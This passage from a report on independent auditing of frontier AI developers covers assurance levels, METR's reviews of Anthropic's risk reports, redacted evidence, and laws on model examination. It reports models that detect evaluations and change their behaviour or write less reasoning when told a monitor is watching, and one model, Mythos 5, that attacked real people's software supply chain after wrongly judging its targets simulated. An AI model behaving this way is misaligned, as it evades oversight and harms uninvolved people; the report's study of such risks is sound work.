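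| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all systems; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first two levels differ most in practice in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model in use is the one being examined.

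Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These costs are much lower than the cost of training a leading model. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

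AAL-4 has to withstand deliberate deception because some of the people relying on an audit may assume the company is cheating. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards. Neither government would accept an audit of the other's companies that depended on those companies being honest, or on monitoring equipment the companies could have altered. The methods for AAL-4 therefore come partly from arms control. Auditors would use attestation to check what the hardware is running, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Several teams would work separately, so that corrupting one would not be enough to defeat the audit.

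### Where today's reviews fall on the scale

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of Brundage's many co-authors work at METR, so their judgement isn't fully independent. METR examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report.

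Access has grown since then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. From August to October 2026, METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers.

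That study resembled AAL-2 in its interviews and records, but not in its access to the models. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

A newer arrangement could go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company computers and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. If they can also repeat the company's tests and follow its decisions for months, their work would probably qualify as AAL-2, although the arrangement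 would still be voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this kind of work, apart from free use of its models, so it avoids the worst incentive of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who were paid by the companies they audited. But an evaluator that can work only if a company lets it have access still has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

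Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

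Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like a safety case. It concerns misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also claims that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but are only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the severe, unnoticed kind.

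Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked entirely from the internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

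METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of a catastrophe had been low in July 2026. Its main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. Even if the conclusion is correct, it has to be checked again as the models become more capable.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the method would probably produce the same finding when the risk was high.

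The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. After reading them, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public report would therefore have put too much trust in one of the main safeguards. The internal version was still Anthropic's own account, and METR did not test the monitoring itself.

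METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier claim by Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had drawn on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

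A researcher can say that a claim is probably true even though the company's evidence for it is poor, but a certifier attests that the maker has shown its product meets the requirements. On METR's findings, a certifier should therefore have refused a certificate in both cases.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic treats it as an early warning of danger if AI progress reaches twice its pace before AI began speeding up the work. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

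In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed the warning threshold. In a separate study, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. The models' limited abilities had reassured METR about misalignment, but if that estimate is right, those abilities may not stay limited for long.

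The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

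California's voting-machine reviewers and NASA's engineers also worked under confidentiality, but they reported to a public authority that could act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give full reports to a company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shorter version. A regulator that received the full report could at least check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

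### Models that suspect a test

Even an auditor with full access to a company's test results has to ask whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published findings from its tests of leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

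Other developers' models also react to being evaluated or monitored. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) adds that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

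Suppose a certifier receives the records of 1,000 test runs in which a model did nothing harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that the model acts harmfully in at most 0.3% of such situations. But if in 960 of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, a cautious certifier might count only the other 40, which would raise the limit to about 7%.

That calculation may be too harsh, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave well either way. The calculation may also be too generous, because a model can suspect a test without writing this down, and the 40 remaining runs may not be typical.

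The certifier needs to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic has measured part of this for its own audits. One AI system examines each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activations, and another scores how far awareness of a test influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored high enough to link this awareness to a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

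The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't conflict. Cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. A model that answers more politely because it suspects a test is less worrying than one that refrains from stealing a password for the same reason.

A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked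 directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against dismissing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing was real. The July incident supports their recommendation, since the model was wrong about what was real. Bad behaviour in a test therefore keeps most of its value as evidence, though good behaviour loses some.

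Volkswagen's engineers had to write the code that recognised an emissions test, so a reviewer could in principle have found it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and this ability may not be located in any particular part of the weights that a reviewer could find. A certifier should therefore ask how often the model suspected a test and whether it behaved differently when it did. Records from real use would also help, because real use gives the model more evidence that the consequences are real. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

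### Who could examine a model by law

By October 2026 Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge leaves the choice of evaluator and the terms of access to the company. Laws and bills differ mainly in how much of that choice they take away:

| Rules | Who examines the model | Who can block it |
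|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Independent evaluators chosen by the developer, with exceptions; the AI Office can also carry out its own evaluation | The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, which must disclose how far it used outsiders | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody |
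| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | A new regulator in the US Commerce Department would set up evaluations | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act (federal bill) | The same kind of regulator | The federal government, which would have to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (federal discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The federal government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

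The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They should also give evaluators access to the model's internals where appropriate, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

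The Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to the model, including its source code. Unlike a notified body, the Office does not have to examine any model before release.

California and New York require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with fines for breaking the rules, but neither state gives outsiders a right to examine a model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues found that the two state laws cover fewer kinds of risk than the European code. For example, they leave out emotional dependence on chatbots, which the code partly covers.

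None of the three federal proposals is law, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator, like Europe's notified bodies, might lack agreed criteria for judging the evidence. The MONITOR Act comes closest to certification, because a developer would need a favourable decision before release. The SAFE AI Act would give examiners the most direct view of a company's work, but most of its measures would take 18 months to begin, a long delay when the leading companies release several models a year.

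### What developers object to

Developers worry that outside access could help thieves and attackers. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading companies have already had AI research stolen. As with source code, inspection on the company's own computers avoids much of this risk, and METR's team now works that way. A company can also show the most sensitive material to only a few examiners. For records that are too sensitive to share, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse them and pass on only the results, though the auditor would then have to trust that system.

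Outsiders can also improve security. An examiner may notice that a company protects its public service well but its training computers badly, a gap the company's own staff may have stopped noticing.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because details of its computing or training are valuable to competitors. Confidential inspection protects those details, but if they are the most informative part of the evidence, readers have to trust the examiner. METR acknowledged that its readers had to trust it more than it would like.

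The strongest objection to requiring approval before release is delay. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks apart, so an audit lasting several months could easily finish after the model it examined had been replaced. A developer that waited for approval might also lose customers to a competitor in a country without such a rule. In response, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors study slow-changing matters, such as management and security, in depth from time to time, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and monitor the rest automatically. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

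A rule that delays only the public release would also fail to cover the period when a company uses a new model internally. In August, Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 to write software and produce training data. If such a model tampered with the company's systems or with the training of its successor, the harm could occur before any pre-release examination began. An examiner already working inside the company might notice it.
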